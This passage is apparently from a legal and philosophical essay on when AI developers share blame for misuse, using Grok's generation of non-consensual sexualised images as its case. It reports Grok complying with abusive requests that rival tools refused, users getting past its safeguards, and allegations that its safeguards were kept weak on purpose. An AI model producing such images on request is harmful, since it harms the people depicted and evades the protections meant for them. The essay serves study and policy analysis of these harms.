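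The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops the three-part test. The governor signed an amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). That bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that has no clause about intervening actors.

The new article uses the term "catastrophic risk", which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces to California's law on the same subject. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone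 has to use that assistance to cause the harm, so the definition includes risks the developer must manage even though they depend on another person's wrongdoing.

Developers still gained more than they lost from this change. The June bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents. It still lets a large developer argue that another person, such as the user, "may be responsible" for the harm, but New York no longer has a statutory test for when that argument should succeed.

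### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

One weakness of the intervening-act principle is that it gives a yes-or-no answer, even though some ways of contributing to harm are worse than others. Moral philosophers have traditionally distinguished between doing harm and merely allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, but almost all of their opponents disagree.

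Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland add a third category, enabling harm, to doing and allowing harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their account using examples in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man at the bottom. Barry and Øverland ask whether the explanation of someone's part in the harm refers to something that person did, and whether an unbroken causal process connects that action to the injury.

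| Category | Something the person did? | Unbroken process from action to injury? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Yes | Yes | Pushing the cart |
| Enabling | Yes | No | Removing a rock that would have stopped the moving cart |
| Allowing | No | No | Failing to put a rock in its way |

On this view, people have to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. For a developer, the sacrifices would include delaying releases and using filters that sometimes block harmless requests.

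Some evidence suggests that ordinary people recognise the middle category. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland gave 240 Americans one cart story each and asked them to classify it. When the man who removed the rock could not have known that anyone was below, 63% called it enabling. When he knew and could easily have left the rock alone, the figure fell to 37%, slightly more than the share who called it doing harm.

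The results don't fit the theory neatly, though. When the man who pushed the cart had no way of knowing about the person below, 53% of participants called that enabling too, although pushing is supposed to be the clearest example of doing harm. They may have been using "enabling" partly as a gentler word for conduct they didn't blame. In a further experiment, on who should pay compensation, participants treated enabling more like doing harm when the enabler was culpable, and more like allowing harm when the enabler was innocent. If that is right, classifying xAI as an enabler doesn't settle how much it owes, which depends heavily on how culpable it was.

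xAI seems to have done more than allow harm. X may merely have allowed harm when users uploaded fakes they had made elsewhere, but xAI built the tool that generated the pictures. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which then uses them to terrorise its people. Barry classifies the sale as enabling harm and considers knowingly supplying the means a particularly bad way of contributing to it.

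The example of removing the rock also fits Grok quite well. For years, the skill and time needed to make a convincing fake were the main protection for most people's photographs. Grok removed that obstacle. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people sometimes reasonably rely on an obstacle staying in place. A woman who posted a holiday photograph in 2019 was arguably relying on the difficulty of making a convincing fake. Some philosophers, however, regard enabling as no worse than allowing.

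One could even argue that xAI did harm. Woollard objects that Barry and Øverland explain a complete causal process in terms of energy and momentum, which doesn't work for cases such as an online bank transfer. Woollard instead asks whether the sequence from action to harm is intact. When Grok's account made a picture and posted it under a woman's photograph, every step after the request took place on systems that xAI or X controlled. If the user's request doesn't break that sequence, xAI did more than enable the harm. A developer whose model someone downloads and runs at home is much more clearly an enabler.

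Barry also has a good answer to the argument that users could have gone to another "nudifying" service. Suppose ten people independently dump waste in a river and fatally poison a woman downstream, though the waste from any five would have been enough to kill her. No one person's waste made the difference, but we wouldn't accept that as an excuse, and each should compensate for the harm. The availability of other tools might show that Grok made less difference to some victims, but it doesn't show that xAI contributed nothing.

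The philosopher John Forge takes a stricter view of designers in his work on weapons research, including *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019). He argues that designing weapons is wrong because it gives people the means to do harm, and because a design outlasts the circumstances that seemed to justify it. A scientist who trusts today's government can't know who will use the design in fifty years. Miller similarly points out that bridges and old computer systems can go on enforcing their designers' values long after the designers have gone.

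Forge's argument depends on weapons being meant to harm, so it applies more directly to an app built to undress people than to a general-purpose model. Forge's point about lasting designs is more troubling for developers that release models for anyone to copy, since they can't take them back. xAI can change Grok, so it has less reason than a weapons designer to worry about misuse in the distant future, but also less excuse for continuing to supply something that people are misusing now.

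### A locksmith, a knife seller and an assistant

Three ordinary cases help to separate the features that matter.

A locksmith teaches an evening class, and months later a student uses what they learned to burgle a house. The locksmith could have predicted that a student might do this but knew of no plan, and the skill has many lawful uses. Most people would blame only the burglar, and the intervening-act principle explains why.

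Now suppose that after class the student asks how to open a particular neighbour's back door while she is away, and the locksmith explains. The student's choice is just as free as before, but the locksmith now shares the blame because the help was for a specific wrong that the locksmith could recognise. A model is in the position of the teacher when it explains in general how locks work, but not when it plans the burglary.

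A seller who hands over a kitchen knife has normally done nothing wrong, even if the buyer later stabs someone. But if the buyer has just said he is going to stab his brother, the seller should refuse. The buyer's act is, if anything, more deliberate in the second case, so a rule based only on how freely the last person acted would wrongly excuse the seller more readily there. Selling the knife in that case is wrong because the buyer has announced his plan and the seller can easily refuse. If the buyer were threatening the seller's life, handing over the knife would be excusable.

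Some of the Reuters prompts were announcements of this sort, and Grok often complied anyway. xAI can fairly reply that none of its employees heard the announcement. It is more like a shopkeeper who has installed a vending machine. But this machine processes what the customer tells it, and rival machines given nearly the same words kept the drawer shut. A shopkeeper who could have had such a machine, and chose one that ignores announcements, has a poor excuse for not having heard this one. (Whether a criminal court would treat that as knowledge is a different question.)

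The last case is an assistant who drafts whatever anyone asks for. A customer supplies a former girlfriend's name and a few facts about her, and asks for a letter that will frighten her. The assistant invents the threats and writes the letter. The assistant is plainly to blame, even though the customer hasn't announced any further plan, because the letter itself is the harmful thing and the assistant wrote most of it. Unlike a knife, which has ordinary uses in a kitchen, the letter has very little use besides frightening her.

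If the customer had falsely said the letter was for a play and shown the assistant a convincing script, the assistant would have a good excuse. A developer is in roughly the same position when someone deliberately circumvents its reasonable safeguards. But the excuse comes from the deception rather than the customer's free choice, since a customer who asks openly chooses just as freely.

Suppose, lastly, that the assistant is a trainee whose employer has said never to turn a customer away. The trainee still shouldn't write the letter, but a good part of the blame now belongs to the employer. If the employer replaces the trainee with software that follows the same instruction, nobody can blame the software. The employer can't escape the trainee's share of the blame on the grounds that no person judged this particular letter, because any business could then shed responsibility for its letters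 by automating them. The customer isn't excused by saying "the AI made it" either.

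## Knowledge and intent: when supplying a tool counts as helping

A shopkeeper whose vending machine hands knives to people who have just announced a stabbing is open to blame. But before convicting the shopkeeper of helping with the stabbing, a criminal court would want to know what the shopkeeper knew and wanted. Some civil claims depend on this too, including the claim that a company aided somebody else's wrong. (Claims for negligence or a defective product mostly concern how careful the company was, so they don't need the same proof.)

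### Four states of mind

Suppose a company runs an online photo editor, and a user makes a nude image of a colleague with it. The company's managers may have had one or more of four states of mind:

- General knowledge: they knew that some users would make such images, but not which ones.
- Specific knowledge: they knew that this user was doing it, perhaps because the colleague had complained.
- Acceptance of the risk: they thought such images quite possible and decided to live with that.
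- Purpose: they wanted users to make such images, perhaps because the feature attracted customers.

Knowing in general that some users will abuse a service is weak evidence of guilt, because the managers of every large photo service know this, including those who spend heavily on preventing abuse. A manager who accepts the abuse has also decided what to do with that knowledge. Courts usually have to infer that decision from conduct, such as leaving out a filter that every rival uses.

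| State of mind | What it can be enough for |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Moral blame, if prevention was easy, but not aiding a crime in the United States |
| Specific knowledge | Loss of the European hosting exemption, if the host doesn't act quickly; sometimes evidence of an intent to help |
| Acceptance of the risk | Aiding a crime in Germany |
| Purpose | Aiding a crime in Germany or the United States, if the person also did something to help |

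English law requires an accessory to intend to assist or encourage the crime (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). But the encouragement can be slight. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough for a husband to say "oh goody" to a man who said he was going to kill the husband's wife.

Only people have these states of mind, so the warnings the Reuters journalists typed into Grok gave xAI's staff no specific knowledge unless someone there read them. After Reuters published its results, the staff could hardly deny knowing that Grok often granted such requests, but this was general rather than specific knowledge.

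### German law on accepting the risk

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether acceptance could make a developer criminally liable under German law. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user generates CSAM, and listed technical and commercial details that could vary. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars then assessed the variations, each pair working separately. Their first answers differed, but they resolved every disagreement in discussion, so it is hard to tell which points another lawyer would dispute.

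In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM on a home computer. The developer trained the model with state-of-the-art measures against such material. The terms of use don't mention CSAM, and the developer cannot see or control what the user does after the download.

The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence by supplying the means, but only if they acted intentionally, because German law does not punish careless involvement in this crime. Intention includes what German lawyers call conditional intent, which roughly means recognising that the crime may happen and accepting it. Someone who honestly trusted that it would not happen lacks that intent. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that technical experts would struggle to claim such trust, given how image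 models are typically used.

The accused would be a human being, because German criminal law does not apply to companies. If a company made the model, the accused would normally be its legal representative, not the engineers. An independent developer or a researcher who published a model could also be liable.

Moderation is probably the most important of the details that vary. A charge of aiding is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, so the baseline developer would probably not face one. Missing or outdated moderation may show that a developer accepted the risk.

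The safeguards must be up to date when the user gains access to the model. For a downloaded model, that is the moment of download, even if the developer released it years earlier. A researcher who put a model in a permanent archive in 2023 could therefore become more exposed to liability each year without doing anything. For a hosted service, the safeguards must be up to date at every request, because the developer can update them at any time.

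Running a service also lets the developer learn what users are doing, and that knowledge can create duties to report offenders, block them or change the system. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting models despite these duties, because hosting lets a developer stop misuse, and because developers may already know enough about likely misuse for a prosecutor to prove intent. Their advice seems sound, though a rule based on knowledge still gives a cautious company some incentive not to look closely at what users make.

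Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the developer from prosecution. The study also treats such a ban as possible evidence that the developer foresaw the risk and accepted it. Inferring foresight is reasonable, but inferring acceptance is doubtful, because a ban usually suggests the opposite and careful developers forbid CSAM too. The ban is stronger evidence of acceptance when the developer has done almost nothing to enforce it.

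The remaining variations have these effects:

| Change to the baseline | Effect on the person responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Another developer modifies the model | Liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, though the original developer may still face some |
| The model is meant for pictures of furniture, or of clothed people | None |
| The developer advertises nudity | Helps to prove intent where other circumstances suggest misuse; advertising CSAM would make intent clear |
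| The model makes only drawings or cartoons | The user may commit no offence without a plan to spread the images, but the developer can't know the user's plans |
| The server is abroad | Little protection, because Germany can prosecute CSAM offences committed elsewhere |
| The service stores requests and images | No liability for storage until the person knows of the CSAM, and then a duty to remove or block it without delay |
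| Users can share results through the service | Possible aiding of distribution, if the person knows and allows it |
| The company sells users' requests and images | Possible liability as a main offender for distribution, if the person knows that they include CSAM |

The study covers one offence under German law. Most of the people Grok digitally undressed in January were adults, so the study's conclusions don't apply directly to images of them. No German court has ruled on the question, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI.

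There is a precedent from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached CSAM through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. The case shows that a prosecutor may charge an executive over what customers do with a service and that a trial judge may convict, but CompuServe carried other people's files and did not generate any.

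### The American cases on products with lawful and unlawful uses

American courts generally require more than acceptance, and much of their reasoning comes from copyright disputes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder over customers' copying. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the machine also had substantial lawful uses. The main one was recording a programme to watch later, which SCOTUSblog calls time-shifting. A company that sells such a product is not responsible for infringement merely because it knows some buyers will infringe.

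Two companies that distributed file-sharing software, Grokster and StreamCast, tried to rely on that rule. The Court held in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005) that the rule does not protect anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". A plaintiff must prove that object through clear expression or other active steps. According to the legal magazine CCBJ, the evidence included the lack of any effort to develop tools against infringement, and an advertising business that earned more when people infringed more. The summary in the Supreme Court Reporter notes that neither knowledge alone nor routine technical support or product updates would have been enough.

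In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs argued that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub by recommending the group's posts and removing too few of them, despite knowing that it used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had treated the group like their billion other users.

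The Court contrasted them with Linda Hamilton, who had lived with a burglar and kept the books for his business in stolen goods. In 1983, an appeals court had held her liable for a murder he committed during a break-in, though she was not there and apparently did not know of it. She had helped with every burglary by turning the loot into money, and violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary.

Under *Taamneh*, a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group, or deliberately selected the group's posts for promotion. The Court also described a sliding scale, on which slight help requires stronger proof of a guilty mind, while direct and extraordinary help makes a guilty mind easier to infer.

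In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun manufacturers over criminals' use of their guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies had aided crimes. The Court accepted that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. It considered this indifference rather than aid, because an aider must take part in a crime as something the aider "wishes to bring about".

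Mexico had also pointed to the guns themselves, including military-style rifles and pistols with names such as "El Jefe". The Court replied that these appeal to many law-abiding customers as well as to cartels. The manufacturers' failure to make serial numbers harder to remove did not help Mexico's case either.

The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which it had upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy for supplying morphine to a doctor who distributed it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts for his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods and kept supplying him after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

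### *Cox v Sony*

The newest case, *Cox v. Sony*, tested how much specific knowledge of misuse counts. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

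On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, so that the service has no substantial lawful use (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The majority also seems to have rejected an older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough (law professor Tyler Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

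Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. In her view, someone who helps a particular person while practically certain that person will do wrong can count as intending the wrong. A person who hands a gun to someone they know will shoot may be liable without wanting anyone shot. She thought Cox was not liable because a notice identified the connection of a household or a whole university, but not the person who had infringed.

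That explanation matters because an AI developer's position can be quite different. A company that hosts a model can often see which account sent a request and what the model produced. If a victim reports an account and the company keeps generating pictures for it, the company knows much more than Cox did. Even that might not be enough for liability under the majority's copyright test, but it could be under Sotomayor's approach.

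### Tolerating misuse and promoting it

In these cases, suppliers that merely tolerated misuse sold a useful product to everyone on the same terms, knew that some customers would abuse it and did less than they could have to stop them. A supplier promoted misuse when it advertised the unlawful use, pressed a suspicious customer to buy more or designed the product around that use. Profit and weak controls support other evidence of promotion, but they don't establish it on their own.

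A broader rule would make telephone companies accomplices to drug deals, and aiding a crime is a serious accusation. But the current rule can seem too generous to companies, since a large one may profit from abuse for years as long as it never says that it wants any. Krook proposes filling part of this gap with strict liability offences for AI developers, which would require no guilty intent and would cover public harm and systemic risks. Prosecutors would not have to prove what managers wanted, but courts would sometimes punish a developer who had tried hard to prevent the harm.

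Grok generates the harmful picture on request, which none of the products in these Supreme Court cases did. Betamax copied programmes, and Twitter displayed what its users had written. Generating the picture is about as direct as help can be on the sliding scale in *Taamneh*, so a court might need less evidence of a guilty mind before inferring that xAI took part. xAI could answer that Grok applied the same settings to everybody, which is the arm's-length relationship that protected Twitter. That answer has some force, but Twitter's software worked the same way whatever the posts contained, whereas xAI chose which kinds of request Grok would refuse. The cases also interpret particular federal statutes, so they don't control a state-law claim over a Grok image.

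### The Texas statute

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act sets an unusually strict test of intent. It forbids developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes, or of helping to produce them (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, two days before Musk's warning.

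The word "sole" sets a high standard. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, explains the same phrase in another part of the Act as meaning that the harm must be the only reason for creating the system. A general-purpose model will almost never meet that test, even if its developer also wanted some users to make illegal images. Even the owner of an app that does nothing but undress people might claim that the intent was to make money. The legislature could have set a lower standard, as it did in the next clause, which forbids "intentionally" distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

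Another section forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit crimes. This provision seems more relevant to a general-purpose tool, but a private plaintiff can't use it because only the state's attorney general can enforce these prohibitions in court. The attorney general must also give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

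The Act also says that a defendant "may not be found liable" if another person uses its system in a manner that the Act prohibits. A court would probably read this to mean that one person's violation does not make another person liable. Read literally, it would protect even a developer who built a system solely to make illegal images, once a customer used it for that purpose. Under either reading, the rule applies only when the state sues for penalties under the Act, so it gives xAI no defence against a woman who sues over her own picture under another law.

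### Evidence that xAI promoted the misuse

The "spicy" mode is evidence that xAI wanted sexual material, but adults may lawfully make much of it, and many customers presumably want nothing illegal. An American court could treat the label much as it treated the pistols with Spanish names. Under the German study's approach, the label would count for slightly more, since advertising nudity helps to prove intent when other circumstances point the same way. The Verge reported one such circumstance in August 2025, when the mode undressed Taylor Swift in a video. After that report, xAI could not plausibly claim not to know that the mode might do this to a real person.

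Musk's posts are harder to assess. The bikini picture is weak evidence of encouragement, since it showed only Musk. The laughing emoji of 2 January looks like stronger evidence, because by then women were complaining in public and French ministers were reporting the images to prosecutors. Under the English rule, a few approving words can count as encouragement. A prosecutor would still have to prove that Musk meant to encourage the unlawful edits and was not just amused by the controversy. The warning of 3 January would help the defence, much as Cox's warnings to its subscribers helped Cox.

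In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, on a more serious theory. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* report, the states allege that Grok's designers deliberately kept its safeguards weak to draw users to a lagging product. Virginia alleges that the defendants saw a market opportunity in sexualised images of real people, including children. The complaints also cite safety instructions under which the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor.

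That instruction could be an attempt to stop Grok from refusing innocent requests, or a sign that somebody accepted an obvious risk. It does not by itself show that anyone wanted illegal images. The alleged business motive would be much stronger evidence of that. If xAI's managers counted on these images to attract customers, they wanted the misuse, even if only as a means to growth. The states have yet to prove any of this.

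Other evidence concerns what xAI knew later. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website. Once *Wired* had published, xAI knew about the material, and leaving it there would be harder to excuse than failing to predict it. Clubic adds that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. The estimate proves that the company knew about the risk, but it is poor evidence that the company welcomed it, because companies going public have to disclose such risks.

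### xAI's answer

xAI's position is that it forbids this material, blocks it and pursues the people who get round the blocks. Its July lawsuit against a user accuses that person of circumventing Grok's safeguards, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, reads that lawsuit as an attempt by xAI to present itself as the neutral supplier of a tool.

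The account suspensions and police reports that xAI lists in the lawsuit are evidence that it did not want users to make CSAM. They help its case less on the January images of women, because most of those came from plain requests and xAI first responded with a warning to users and a paywall. A company can oppose child abuse and still be content for its product to put women in see-through bikinis, so a court would have to consider xAI's intent separately for each kind of image.

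### The French criminal investigation

The French investigation is the most advanced public test of whether any of this is a crime. Prosecutors added the Grok images to the existing case against X after two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, reported them. The maximum penalty for the deepfake offence is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to prosecutors quoted in itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

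On 3 February French police and Europol searched X's Paris office. By then the case also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and allegations that X had boosted far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that it had handed the case to investigating judges. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. The request could include the three companies because French criminal law, unlike German law, can hold companies liable. Formal investigation comes before any decision on a trial and does not establish guilt.

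The prosecutors have also said they suspect that somebody deliberately encouraged the controversy over Grok's images. Proof would matter a great deal, but they would need to show exactly what the person encouraged. Stirring up an argument about existing images is cynical, but it doesn't help anyone make them. Urging users to make more images to keep the argument going would be promotion, even if the person only wanted publicity.

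## What safeguards a developer owes against foreseeable misuse

A company may have been careless even if it never wanted anyone to misuse its tool. For example, it can sincerely forbid abusive images in its terms but release an image editor without a working filter. Negligence claims, product claims and most regulatory duties concern failures like this, so they depend on how much protection against misuse is enough.

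Law and ordinary morality usually require precautions in proportion to how likely and how grave the misuse is, weighed against the burden of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Keeping a man on the barge during working hours would have been a small burden compared with the risk, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

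Deliberate wrongdoing counts towards the probability of harm (P) if a reasonable developer would have expected it before release. A developer could easily have expected people to use an image editor that accepts photographs of strangers to digitally undress women, because "nudifying" apps had offered this for years.

### A filter that makes two kinds of mistake

A hypothetical image tool receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 20,000 (2%) are abusive and 980,000 are legitimate. Its developer is considering a filter that would stop 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuse 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Each day, the filter would prevent 18,000 abusive outputs and refuse 4,900 legitimate requests.

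The filter wrongly refuses about 0.27 requests for each abusive output it prevents (4,900 / 18,000). If it costs almost nothing to run, it is worth having as long as one abusive output is more than about 0.27 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. To defend leaving it out, the developer would have to believe that refusing to brighten someone's holiday picture is more than three and a half times as bad as making a fake nude of a schoolteacher.

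How strict to make the filter is a harder decision. Suppose that the developer could also choose either of two stricter settings:

| Setting | Abusive outputs prevented | Legitimate requests refused | Extra refusals per extra output prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: stops 90%, wrongly refuses 0.5% | 18,000 | 4,900 | 0.27 |
| Strict: stops 95%, wrongly refuses 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 14.7 |
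| Very strict: stops 99%, wrongly refuses 10% | 19,800 | 98,000 | 98 |

Moving from the standard setting to the strict one prevents another 1,000 abusive outputs but adds 14,700 refusals, or about 15 for each output prevented. The strict setting's overall average is only about one refusal per abusive output because it includes the 18,000 outputs that the standard setting would already have prevented. The additional refusals may be justified for CSAM but not for swimwear, which is a reason to set the filter separately for each kind of harm.

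The result also depends on how common the abuse is. If only 0.02% of requests were abusive, the standard setting would prevent 180 outputs and refuse about 5,000 legitimate requests, or 28 refusals for each output prevented. A filter against very rare abuse is therefore justified only if its error rate is much lower or the harm is much graver, as it plainly is for requests for help with a nerve agent.

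The sum leaves out who bears each harm. The 4,900 people refused are the company's customers, who can complain or leave. The women in the 18,000 pictures often have no dealings with the company. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will notice nearly all of the cost of filtering and very little of the benefit, and one purpose of liability is to correct that imbalance.

The calculation also treats every request as separate, though a determined user will try again. If the filter misses one abusive request in ten at random, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can limit accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, but then it has to look at accounts as well as requests.

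Some people would object to adding up the harms, because they believe a woman has a right not to have a machine generate nude images of her for strangers, and that no number of mildly inconvenienced customers can outweigh that right. I would not apply this view without exception, because only a tool that refuses every request can be certain never to produce such an image. But the view does explain why few people would accept abusive images simply because the filter annoyed enough customers.

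### Design defects in American law

American product liability law applies this weighing to the product's design. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant normally has to identify the alternative. For Grok, that could be a check on finished images or a block on removing clothes from uploaded photographs. Evidence that rival tools blocked the same prompts helps the claimant by showing that a safer design was practical and that companies could sell it.

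The law is more favorable to claimants in California, where several of the private suits over Grok images are pending. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps a woman who knows what Grok did to her photograph but has no access to xAI's filters.

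A manufacturer can be liable for harm from a foreseeable use of its product, even one it didn't intend. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it did not make cars to be crashed. The appeals court answered that collisions are foreseeable and that the manufacturer had to take reasonable care to make them less injurious. Drivers seldom crash on purpose, though, and courts have been more reluctant to fault a design when someone used the product to cause harm deliberately.

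US courts have not resolved whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against a chatbot app insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

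If other courts adopt this approach, the missing filter would count as part of a product, but the generated picture probably wouldn't. A claimant would therefore do better to base the claim on the missing filter. xAI could reply that the picture caused the injury, so the design claim is really a claim about content. But a car without seat belts has a design defect even when the windscreen causes the injury.

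### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is clearer about software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly defines software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to the preamble, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, and the preamble gives the content of media files as an example. The directive therefore covers the image generator as a product but probably treats the image it produces as information.

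The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if, given its reasonably foreseeable use, it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Bystanders as well as customers can claim, which matters to people whose pictures were altered with a tool they never used.

The Directive is less useful to victims than it first appears, for two reasons. It compensates death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of data and medically recognised psychological harm, but not an invasion of privacy alone. A woman who developed depression because of a fake nude might have a claim, but one who was humiliated and furious would need another law. The preamble also limits foreseeable misuse to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives examples such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Generating a fake nude of a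 colleague is foreseeable, but hard to call "not unreasonable". A claimant would do better to argue that the tool lacked safety features that other legislation required.

### The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and both began to apply on 2 December. They bar companies from placing two kinds of AI system on the EU market, putting them into service or using them. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a legal right to do so, such as police investigators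 and those testing a system's safeguards.

On their own, those words might ban almost every capable image model, so a further paragraph limits them. For providers, roughly the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, the ban applies in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the prohibited material, as a nudification app is. The second is when the system's design, training or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

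The second situation involves general-purpose tools. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban covers ordinary chatbots and image generators as well as purpose-built apps, but for a general-purpose tool it applies only to the part that generates the forbidden material. The word "reproducible" sensibly rules out a case based on a single anomalous image.

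The ban covers few users. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo for his own amusement is therefore left to the criminal law. The ban falls almost entirely on companies, unlike Musk's warning of 3 January, which addressed only users.

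The ban would also not cover many of the pictures that started the dispute. It applies to images showing genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, but not to partial nudity in which the intimate parts stay hidden. Grok could therefore edit a photo to show a stranger in an ordinary bikini without breaching the ban. Lawyers will presumably dispute whether it covers see-through swimwear.

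A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that sold only fake nudes would risk a fine of at most €140,000, which seems odd because such companies are the ban's most obvious targets.

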